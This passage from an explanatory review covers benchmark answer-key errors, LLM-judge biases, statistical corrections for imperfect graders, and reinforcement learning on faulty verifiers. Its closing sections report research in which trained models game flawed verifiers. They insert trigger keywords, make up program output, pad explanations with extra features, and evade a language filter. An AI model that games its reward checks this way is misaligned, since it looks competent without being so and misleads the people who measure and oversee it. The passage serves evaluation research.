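1. Draw a random sample from the accepted answers and another from the rejected ones.
2. Mix them and hide the grader's verdicts from the reviewers. Ideally, the reviewers solve each question before they see the key or the model's answer.
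3. Estimate the share of wrong verdicts in each sample and multiply it by the size of the group it came from.

Reviewing 100 answers from each group, at the error rates above, would give an estimate of 64%, with a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. Reviewing 200 rejected answers instead would narrow the margin to less than 2 points, but the estimate would be wrong, at 70%.

Auditing both sides also gives the grader's error rates. In the example, 60 of the 360 wrong answers passed, a false positive rate of 17%, and 100 of the 640 correct ones failed, a false negative rate of 16%. *J* is therefore 0.68.

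Nobody audited the 104 HLE-Physics questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had passed in the selection run. Wrong answers rarely match an exact key by chance, so the bias from these questions may be small. If a tenth of them were faulty and the model had always matched their keys, dropping the faulty ones too would lower its score only from 79% to about 77%. Such matches may have occurred on UGPhysics, where the model had 83 right answers on the original 100 questions but only 75.5 on the 82 that remained. If it performed about equally well on those 82 both times, seven or eight of its original passes came from questions that the auditors judged faulty.

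How many false positives there are depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure, as with the patches that maintainers rejected for style. Yeadon and colleagues had experts and AI models check the full working of 237 solutions. By the corrected keys, 154 reached the right answer, but 24 of those contained a false step. If the benchmark is meant to test derivations, about one in six accepted solutions is a false positive, and comparing answers with a key can't detect the false steps.

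### Changing only the reference

Ansari and colleagues changed the questions between their two sets of scores, generated new answers and, on some benchmarks, changed the grader. Measuring the effect of the reference alone requires keeping the outputs and test items fixed. *Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) does this for a benchmark of software that finds personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in text in six languages.

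Two annotators independently marked the personal information in nearly every text, and the benchmark's makers combined the two sets of labels into the reference they released. Experts later relabelled about a tenth of the texts from scratch, which gave 2,628 texts with two defensible references. Kulshreshtha and colleagues treated each annotator's labels as a system's output and scored them against both references, using F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

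| F1 score | Shipped reference | Experts' reference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 91.6 | 86.7 | −5.0 |
| Annotator B | 88.8 | 86.8 | −2.0 |
| A's lead over B | +2.8 | −0.1 | −3.0 |

Annotator A is clearly ahead when graded against the shipped reference, but the two annotators are tied when graded against the experts' reference. An undocumented software default caused the difference. When the annotators disagreed and nobody adjudicated, the software kept A's version 98.7% of the time, so the shipped reference was partly a copy of A's own output.

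Kulshreshtha and colleagues propose that benchmarks report a *reference-sensitivity band* next to their scores, to show how far the choice of reference alone can move a score. They compute it as follows:

1. Score each fixed output against both references on the same items and take the difference.
2. Draw a new sample of items at random, with repeats allowed, and recompute the difference. Repeating this 2,000 times gives a 95% interval.
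3. Take the output whose score moved most. The upper end of its interval is the band.

Annotator A's score moved by 4.95 points (interval 3.2 to 6.3), so the band is 6.3 points. This includes the advantage A got from being compared with a partial copy of its own labels. The band computed from annotator B is 3.4 points.

The band is not a significance test, because two systems can differ by less than 6.3 points and still keep the same order under both references if their scores move together. Kulshreshtha and colleagues therefore also tested the change in A's lead directly and found an interval from 2.0 to 3.9 points, which excludes zero. These sizes apply only to this benchmark, and models may be affected differently because the outputs came from people. The experts' labels also contain errors, so the band measures how much the two references disagree, not how far either is from the truth.

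For the physics benchmarks, researchers could score the same saved answers to the same questions against both the original and corrected answer keys. This would separate the effect of correcting the key from the effects of dropping questions and making new attempts, and it would require only the saved answers and both versions of the key.

### Revised exams

Several groups have audited or revised Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions are wrong or misleading* reports that FutureHouse, a research organisation, audited the biology and chemistry questions. The experts who vetted the exam had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully. *HLE-Verified* (2026) audits the whole exam and revises faulty questions and keys where possible. Models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam, and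 30 to 40 points higher on items where the question or key had been wrong.

The exam's makers have since released a smaller version, HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes it as "refined and updated", with 1,000 questions, 272 of which include an image. Half the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. The description doesn't specify which questions or answers the makers corrected. Since the original had 2,500 questions, a model's score could change because of corrected keys or because the remaining questions are easier or harder. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, an AI model checks whether each answer equals the key. This should prevent most errors like the one in the rope question, but the checker makes mistakes of its own.

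CritPt's makers have also released a revised version. The best score on the original is still only 35.7%, by Claude Fable 5.2. Ansari and colleagues note that an earlier model, Fable 5.1, scored 88.4% on a version for which Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the problem statements. The tests also used different graders and numbers of attempts, so the corrections may not explain the whole difference.

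Faults on this scale also occur in mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems in a benchmark of very hard mathematics questions.

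## Answers graded by language models

An essay, a summary or a research plan has no single right answer, so developers often have another language model, the *judge*, grade it. A judge either gives a verdict on a single answer or chooses the better of two answers to the same request.

Researchers measure a judge's accuracy by comparing its decisions with those of people. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had eleven open models choose the better answer in each pair from five datasets. With a standard prompt, the models agreed with the human annotators 72.3% of the time. Agreement rose to 79.1% when the models also saw an answer by GPT-4o, a stronger model, and instructions on how to use it. The researchers' own prompt without the GPT-4o answer reached 73.7%, so about a fifth of the gain came from better wording.

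Judges that grade single answers can err mainly in one direction. *Checking the Checkers* collects error rates from many studies. In one, a language model that graded mathematics answers accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones (*J* = 0.50). In another, a model trained specifically to grade accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones (*J* = 0.59). The first judge scores weak models too high, and the second scores strong models too low.

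### Position, length and self-preference

Judges that compare two answers often favour one position. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on pairs in which one answer was known to be better. All nine leaned towards the answer labelled A, although the prompt warned them against this. To offset such bias, Shi and colleagues ran each comparison twice, with the order swapped, and averaged the results. Swapping stops the bias from favouring one model, but it doesn't restore the information lost to the bias. For example, a judge that always chose the first answer would be right exactly half the time.

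Swapping the order of two answers does not correct a judge's preference for long ones, because their lengths stay the same. Shi and colleagues list this preference among the known biases of judges, and in their prompt they ask for brief answers and discourage extra content. Such an instruction could also make a judge penalise useful detail, so developers need to check the judge's choices against human ones.

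Some judges also accept answers that have nothing to do with the question. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment in which each "answer" was only a single symbol, such as a colon, or a generic opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. Larger judges did not reliably accept fewer of them.

A judge's preference for its own output is harder to measure, because its answer may really be better. Comparing that answer with work that people have rated higher avoids this problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

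More capable models do not seem to favour their own output any less. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which the more capable models were no less biased and sometimes more so. The effect may depend on the task and on how closely the judge is related to the model it grades. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models trained to have different characters grade the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models with their own character or from their own model family.

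### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests judges on a task where experts often disagree. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the judge must pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers rated higher. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, so a judge's preference for its own writing should not favour either proposal.

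For each research question, four researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues estimated agreement by comparing the two pairs' preferences. Agreement was 53% before discussion, and 68% after discussion for preferences held with strong confidence. They kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left a final set of 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

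The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels on 60% of the pairs. The margin of error is about 10 points, so this is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near 50%. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. If those 74 are among the 92 pairs, it matched the labels on only about 4 of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how well each proposal answers it.

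The 77% figure also only approximates human performance. For each proposal, Baig and colleagues drew a score at random from the researchers in the other discussion pair, so the two scores they compared could come from different people. The same researcher from the other pair had scored both proposals in only 50 cases, and agreement in those cases was 83%.

Agreement between experts differs from accuracy, as with the essay raters. If the experts' preferences are equally accurate and their errors are independent, 77% agreement means each expert is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then match only about 87% of the labels.

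A judge that picks the better proposal 60% of the time, whether it comes first or second, has a *J* of 0.2. Suppose one team's proposals are really better than another's in 70% of pairs. The judge would pick the first team's proposals in only 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 54% of pairs, so a large difference would look like almost none.

### Correcting a judge's score

To correct a judge's score, developers solve the earlier formula for accept-or-reject graders for the true accuracy, θ. Medical testing writes it with *sensitivity*, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *specificity*, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. These are one minus the false negative rate and one minus the false positive rate, so the result is

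true accuracy = (score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is *J*. Rogan and Gladen derived this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to language models.

Suppose a judge gives a model a score of 0.72, and its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity 0.80. The corrected accuracy is

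(0.72 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.52 / 0.70 = 0.743

The judge wrongly rejects 7.4% of all answers and wrongly accepts 5.1%, so the raw score is 2.3 points too low. The two errors would cancel for a model with a true accuracy of two thirds. This judge's scores are too high for less accurate models and too low for more accurate ones.

#### How uncertain is the corrected score?

Developers estimate sensitivity and specificity from a *calibration set*, a sample of answers that both experts and the judge have graded. The corrected score is therefore uncertain for two reasons, the limited number of test answers and the limited number of expert labels. If the judge grades *n* test answers and the calibration set contains *m*₀ wrong answers and *m*₁ correct ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

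[score(1 − score)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/*m*₀ + θ² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/*m*₁] / *J*²

Having the judge grade more test answers shrinks only the first term, because the other two depend on the expert labels. Dividing by *J*² magnifies all three.

The table shows the margin of error for a 95% confidence interval, in percentage points, for a model with a true accuracy of 74.3% and 1,000 test answers. Half the labels are for correct answers and half are for wrong answers.

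| Judge (sensitivity, specificity) | 50 expert labels | 200 expert labels | 800 expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *J* = 0.7 (0.90, 0.80) | ±14 | ±8 | ±5 |
| *J* = 0.4 (0.75, 0.65) | ±35 | ±18 | ±11 |
| *J* = 0.2 (0.65, 0.55) | ±75 | ±40 | ±24 |

With the weakest judge, the interval is too wide for most purposes even with 800 labels. Calculating the margin from the 1,000 verdicts alone, as if the judge made no errors, would give about 3 points in every row.

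#### Dividing the labels

The best division of labels follows from the last two terms of the variance. For a fixed total, it is

*m*₀ : *m*₁ = (1 − θ)√(specificity(1 − specificity)) : θ√(sensitivity(1 − sensitivity))

For the judge with a *J* of 0.7, the best split of 200 labels is 63 wrong answers and 137 correct ones, which only narrows the margin from 7.9 to 7.6 points. The gain is larger for a stronger model. At a true accuracy of 95%, the best split is 13 wrong answers and 187 correct ones, which narrows the margin from 8.6 to 6.8 points. Almost all of this model's answers are correct, so the correction depends mostly on how often the judge rejects correct answers.

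The judge's sensitivity and specificity are unknown at the start, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests a pilot with about 10 labels each for correct and incorrect answers to estimate them and choose how to split the labels between the two groups. But experts may not know which answers are wrong until they have graded them, and choosing answers by the judge's verdict instead would distort both estimates.

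#### When the correction is worth using

Expert labels also give a direct estimate of accuracy if they cover a random sample of the model's answers. With 200 such labels and no judge, the margin of error would be 6.1 points, smaller than the 7.6 points from the correction with the best split. Combining the labels with the judge's verdicts through prediction-powered inference, the method used above for robot trials, would reduce the margin to about 4.7 points.

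Rogan and Gladen's correction is attractive mainly because it can reuse labels collected for another model. It needs only the judge's sensitivity and specificity, whereas prediction-powered inference needs labels for the model under test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that the correction remains unbiased as long as sensitivity and specificity are the same on the calibration and test answers, even if the answers differ in other ways, such as how often they are right.

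### Two models, one calibration set

The rates often do not stay the same. Suppose two models are both correct 70% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct answers from each. It rejects 80% of the first model's wrong answers but only 65% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes more persuasively. The raw scores are

first model: 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.690

second model: 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.735

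The second model seems 4.5 points better. If developers estimate the judge's rates on the first model and apply them to both, the corrected scores are 70.0% and 76.4%, because dividing by *J* widens the false gap to 6.4 points. Labeling more of the first model's answers would only narrow the interval around this wrong result. With the judge's rates on the second model, that model's corrected score is (0.735 + 0.65 − 1)/0.55 = 0.70, the same as the first model's.

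The studies collected in *Checking the Checkers* suggest that these rates can change a lot. The specificity of one judge, which had no reference answers, fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model it graded became stronger. If the judge's sensitivity stayed at 0.90 and the stronger model's true accuracy was 80%, correcting that model's score with the old specificity would give about 98%. The same judge rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter, so a calibration set with easier questions than the test would also give misleading rates.

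#### Checking the rates before sharing them

Before trusting a corrected comparison, Fiedler recommends checking that *J* is well above zero for both models and that Δ*J*, the difference between their values of *J*, is small. Both checks need confidence intervals and some expert labels for each model, and those labels reduce the saving from sharing.

Fiedler points out that a Δ*J* of zero is not sufficient, because the judge's error rates can differ between two models with the same *J*. Suppose the judge's false positive and false negative rates are 0.2 and 0.1 for one model and 0.1 and 0.2 for another, so *J* is 0.7 for both. If both models have a true accuracy of 70%, their raw scores are 69% and 59%, and correcting both scores with the first model's rates widens the gap from 10 points to 14. Comparing the false positive and false negative rates separately is therefore safer.

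Fiedler's study of MMLU-Pro shows how several corrections perform on real answers. As described earlier, the raw scores on the biology questions reversed the true ranking of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen when Mistral Large is the judge, with 95% intervals in brackets. PPI++ is a version of prediction-powered inference that gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative.

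| Gemma's lead, in points | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

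In biology, the checks would have given reason not to use a shared calibration set, because *J* was close to zero for Gemma and the interval for Δ*J* excluded zero. The shared correction made the false result much worse, and its interval excluded the true lead by a wide margin. Separate calibration removed the confident error but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ gave the right direction but too large a lead for Gemma.

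In mathematics, the checks gave little warning. *J* was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for Δ*J*, from −0.25 to 0.02, included zero. The shared correction still nearly doubled the false gap between two models that were about equally good. A wide interval for Δ*J* may include zero only because there are too few labels to detect a difference.

Replacing the judge with Gemma 4 31B did not solve the problem. The raw biology scores still put Gemma 3 behind by 11.5 points, and the shared correction increased the gap to 21.8 points. Gemma 4 underrated a model from its own family, so bias toward that family cannot explain the reversal.

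### How many expert labels can a judge save?

If a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. This is Kohli's summary of a result that Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2025).

The reason is easiest to see for a judge that accepts or rejects answers. Suppose its verdicts are free and unlimited, and experts label a random sample of the model's answers. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. The best possible correction then needs 1 − ρ² times as many labels as experts working without a judge, where

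ρ² = *J*² × θ(1 − θ) / [score × (1 − score)]

In the worked example with a score of 0.72, ρ² is 0.46, so the judge can save up to 46% of the labels.

If a judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers, the judge must reject at least as many correct answers as wrong ones. A judge that accepted every answer would be right exactly as often as the model. Compared with that judge, each wrong answer rejected adds one right verdict, and each correct answer rejected removes one.

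The most informative judge of this kind rejects every wrong answer and an equal number of correct ones. For this judge, the formula gives ρ² = 1 − 1/(2θ), so the share of labels still needed is 1/(2θ). That share is 67% when the model's true accuracy θ is 75%, 56% when it is 90%, and close to 50% only when it is near 100%.

This argument makes three assumptions:

- The judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers. For a question with two options, a judge that solves it and compares answers gives a correct verdict exactly when its own answer is right. With more options, its verdict can be right even if its answer is wrong, and for some tasks checking an answer is easier than finding one.
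- *J* is not negative. A judge that was always wrong would be perfectly informative, because developers could reverse its verdicts.
- The experts' labels are for the model under test. Reusing labels from other models could save more, but only if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them.

The limit does not apply to a judge that is more accurate than the model. If the judge in the worked example had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, the best correction would need 23% of the labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also identifies combinations of accuracy and error rates for which a judge gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone.

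A good reference answer can also make the judge more accurate, as it did in Shi and colleagues' experiment. But if experts have to write an answer for every question, this saves their time only when developers reuse the answers for many models.

These limits matter most for the newest models, because there may be no stronger judge to grade them. A panel of weaker judges might seem like a solution.

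### Panels of judges

If nine judges made independent errors and were each right about two thirds of the time, a majority vote would be right much more often than any one of them. Kohli tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and their majority choice served as the reference.

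The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. When *k* judges have errors with an average correlation φ, averaging their verdicts reduces the random variation only as much as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent judges would. For this panel, the formula gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, so nine judges were worth about two. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

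The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% predicted for independent judges. On three other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, but developers would need some trustworthy labels to identify that judge. Kohli also tried weighting the votes and estimating each judge's errors, but the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges.

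Some items are hard for everyone, so even unrelated judges would make errors on the same items. Kohli's prediction of 94% allows for this by grouping items by how much the human annotators disagreed, and shared difficulty explained only a small part of the gap. Some of the "errors" may also be defensible, because the reference is a majority opinion and many items were ambiguous. But the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 judges on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and to 2.0 on a different task with fixed right answers.

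Choosing judges from different companies lowered their average correlation only slightly, from about 0.44 for models in the same family to 0.39 for models in different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors can be even more closely related. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each model was right on 91–93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

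Hossain and colleagues did find more independence between strong and weak models. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small open models raised this to 3.8. Yet the majority vote of all eleven was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second dataset, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. The effective number of independent judges therefore does not show which panel is most accurate.

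Correlated errors can also make a comparison look more certain than it is. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs of answers produce 1,000 votes, but not 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 pairs and tested whether one set of answers was significantly better. On one group of questions, treating every vote as independent gave a significant result in 79% of samples, while treating each pair as one observation gave one in 52%. On mathematics questions, the two tests disagreed in at most 2% of samples.

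Even a unanimous panel can't replace expert labels. Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 29 (9.1%). If developers used such a panel to label a calibration set, any errors it shared with the judge under test would count as correct verdicts, and the judge would seem more accurate than it is.

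## Training language models on faulty verifiers

Developers use test suites, answer keys and judges to train language models as well as to score them. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a model answers questions, an automatic checker called a *verifier* accepts or rejects each answer, and training makes answers like the accepted ones more likely. Most open reasoning models now learn partly this way. If the verifier accepts wrong answers, the model may learn to produce them.

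### How verdicts become a training signal

The usual method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes several answers to the same question, often four or eight.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's *advantage*.
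4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, the average reward is 0.25. Before the division, the accepted answers have an advantage of +0.75 and the rejected ones −0.25. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Subtracting the average also removes part of the verifier's error. Suppose the false positive and false negative rates depend only on whether an answer is correct, and let *t* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. By the earlier formula for accept-or-reject graders,

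expected reward = false positive rate + *J* × *t*

expected group average = false positive rate + *J* × (share of correct answers)

The false positive rate appears in both lines, so it cancels in the subtraction:

expected advantage before division = *J* × (*t* − share of correct answers)

With a false positive rate of 0.2, a false negative rate of 0.1 and a group that is half correct, correct answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2. The group average is 0.55, so the advantages are +0.35 and −0.35, where a perfect verifier would give +0.5 and −0.5. The verifier's errors multiply the advantages by 0.7, which is *J*. The false positive rate still weakens the signal by lowering *J*, but the constant bonus it gives to all answers has no effect.

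### Random errors

*Rate or Fate?* turns this into a prediction about the whole course of training. Let *p* be the probability of a wrong answer to a question, σ the standard deviation of the rewards and η the learning rate. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, *p* changes over time at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = −η × (*J*/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

Every factor except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines whether the model improves or gets worse. When *J* is positive, wrong answers become rarer, though more slowly than with a perfect verifier. When *J* is zero, the model drifts without improving, and when *J* is negative, wrong answers become more common. By the formula, progress also nearly stops when *p* is close to 0 or 1. For example, if a model never answers a question correctly, training has no correct answers to reinforce.

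The study tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on Python problems and flipping the verdicts of the problems' tests at random. Training ran for 1,410 steps with groups of eight answers.

| *J* | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved on the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
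| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The results follow the sign of *J*. At a *J* of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, and the division by σ may explain why. If the model answers a question correctly 13% of the time, a verifier with only false negatives accepts few answers, so σ is small and *J*/σ is 1.55. For a verifier with only false positives, *J*/σ is 0.68. The difference is smaller in real groups of eight answers, because many groups contain no accepted answer. Later in training, when most answers are correct, *J*/σ is higher for the verifier with only false positives.

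According to the theory, random errors change only the speed of learning, so a model trained long enough would end up equally good for any *J* above zero. The experiment was too short to confirm this. The theory also predicts an exception when training penalises the policy for moving away from the original model, as is common. The policy then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a lower *J* permanently leaves it with more wrong answers.

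#### How much noise can a model tolerate?

Large amounts of random error sometimes reduce accuracy only slightly. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and reversed all the rewards for a random share of the questions. With 40% of questions reversed (*J* = 0.2), the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, rose from about 5% to a best of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without errors. At 50%, where *J* is zero, training failed. They used an older algorithm, PPO, which compares rewards with a learned estimate instead of the group's average.

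Llama-3.1-8B was much less robust. It collapsed with 30% of questions reversed, although *J* was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning at that value. Lv and colleagues attribute this to weaker reasoning ability, since Llama also gained less from training without errors.

The Qwen result may depend more on the model than on the reward. When Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "First, I need to" and ignored the answers, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 70.2%, although its accuracy later fell as its reasoning grew too long to finish. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from bringing out abilities the model already had. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, reports that random rewards raised a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

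One suggested explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the test. It could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Other researchers point to details of the training algorithm or to the strength of the original model. The question remains open, so for now, high scores for Qwen models on MATH-500 are weak evidence that a noisy verifier is good enough.

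Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance on short Python problems. They reversed the rewards of whole groups at random while training Qwen3 8B. Late in training, the average score was within 1 point of the error-free run's score at error rates up to 20%, and about 2 points lower at 30%. It fell sharply at error rates of 40% and above. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the confidence intervals include larger losses.

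Reversing individual answers lowered the best score more than reversing whole groups did. At an error rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with individual answers reversed, 0.891 with whole groups reversed and 0.900 without errors. *J* is 0.8 in both noisy cases, so it does not explain the difference. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite, and reversed whole groups because they thought errors in individual answers would only slow learning.

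The group's average helps explain the result. If all eight answers are wrong, reversing every reward gives them all a 1, so the advantages stay at zero. Reversing only one reward makes that answer the only accepted one, with an advantage of 2.6 after division by the standard deviation. Single reversals average out over many groups, but they make training more erratic.

### Planted faults in an exact verifier

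All these errors were random, so the policy could not learn to cause or avoid them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied systematic errors by adding faults to an otherwise exact verifier. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers perfectly, so they could record both the faulty reward and the true one throughout training.

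They trained two main models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 new problems per step. They distinguish four outcomes:

- *Ideal*: the verifier makes almost no errors, and accuracy rises as it should.
- *Delay*: accuracy rises more slowly but ends up at a similar level.
- *Plateau*: accuracy rises but stops well below the ideal level.
- *Collapse*: accuracy eventually falls, sometimes to almost zero.

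| Planted fault | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% | – |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
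| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

(Accuracy on 500 new problems after training.)

With half of its correct answers rejected, OLMo3-7B was still 13.5 points below the ideal run when training ended, so the label "delay" understates the effect.

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to write English that the language detector misclassified. Both then improved at arithmetic. However, if the verifier rejects every answer in a subject, the model can't avoid the false negatives and gets no signal in that subject.

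False positives let the models earn rewards without improving. When the verifier accepted answers close to the correct value, its false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then got the same reward, so the advantages disappeared and learning stopped.

#### Why the two keywords had different effects

Training reinforced the whole style of answer that each keyword belonged to, not just the keyword. With "Certainly", the models began with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic, but with "python" they wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output. One such answer for the sum above was −33.054, when the correct result is 79.637.

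Egashira and colleagues measure this link with the *conditional advantage*. They take the outputs that contain the trigger and average the advantages that an exact verifier would have given them. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger are correct more often than other answers to the same questions. The researchers then repeated the experiment with about 60 short phrases as triggers, including these four:

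| Trigger phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases that correlated with correct answers led to a plateau. "Reason step by" was common and correlated with wrong answers, and the model ended up repeating the instructions instead of solving the problem. "Let me verify" also correlated with wrong answers, but it was rarer, and it disappeared as the model learned to give correct answers without it.

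The effect also depends on how often the fault occurs. When the verifier accepted "python" outputs only half the time, the models no longer exploited the fault, and training was close to ideal. This is probably because a wrong answer with the keyword then earned 0.5 on average, while a correct answer always earned 1. If the fault occurs every time, both earn 1, so the reward does not favor correct answers. At 80%, training was much slower but did not fully collapse.

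The same fault can also affect models differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the fault triggered by that word had no effect. But when the verifier accepted approximate answers, the model's accuracy collapsed at most of the tolerances tested, probably because it could already produce nearly correct answers.

The main pattern held with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. But the study covers one arithmetic task, and nobody would deliberately build a verifier that accepts every output containing a certain word.

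#### More realistic faults

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) gave verifiers faults that resemble common shortcuts. Their models had to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request by naming the features of the request that decided it. The researchers could compute these features exactly, so they could score every explanation during training, with a perfect explanation scoring 1.

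Training a small model on the exact score raised that score from 0.731 to 0.871 on new programs. One faulty verifier checked only whether the features named in an explanation were enough to determine the decision, so an explanation that named every feature always passed. A model trained on this verifier learned to name unnecessary features. In one example from late in training, it named eight features when three decided the outcome. The faulty verifier's score reached 0.940 while the exact score fell to 0.667.

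Another verifier checked only whether the model had stated the decision correctly. The model nearly always had, so all the answers in a group usually got the same reward, and 137 of 150 training steps taught the model nothing. Training with an AI judge, by contrast, did no harm.

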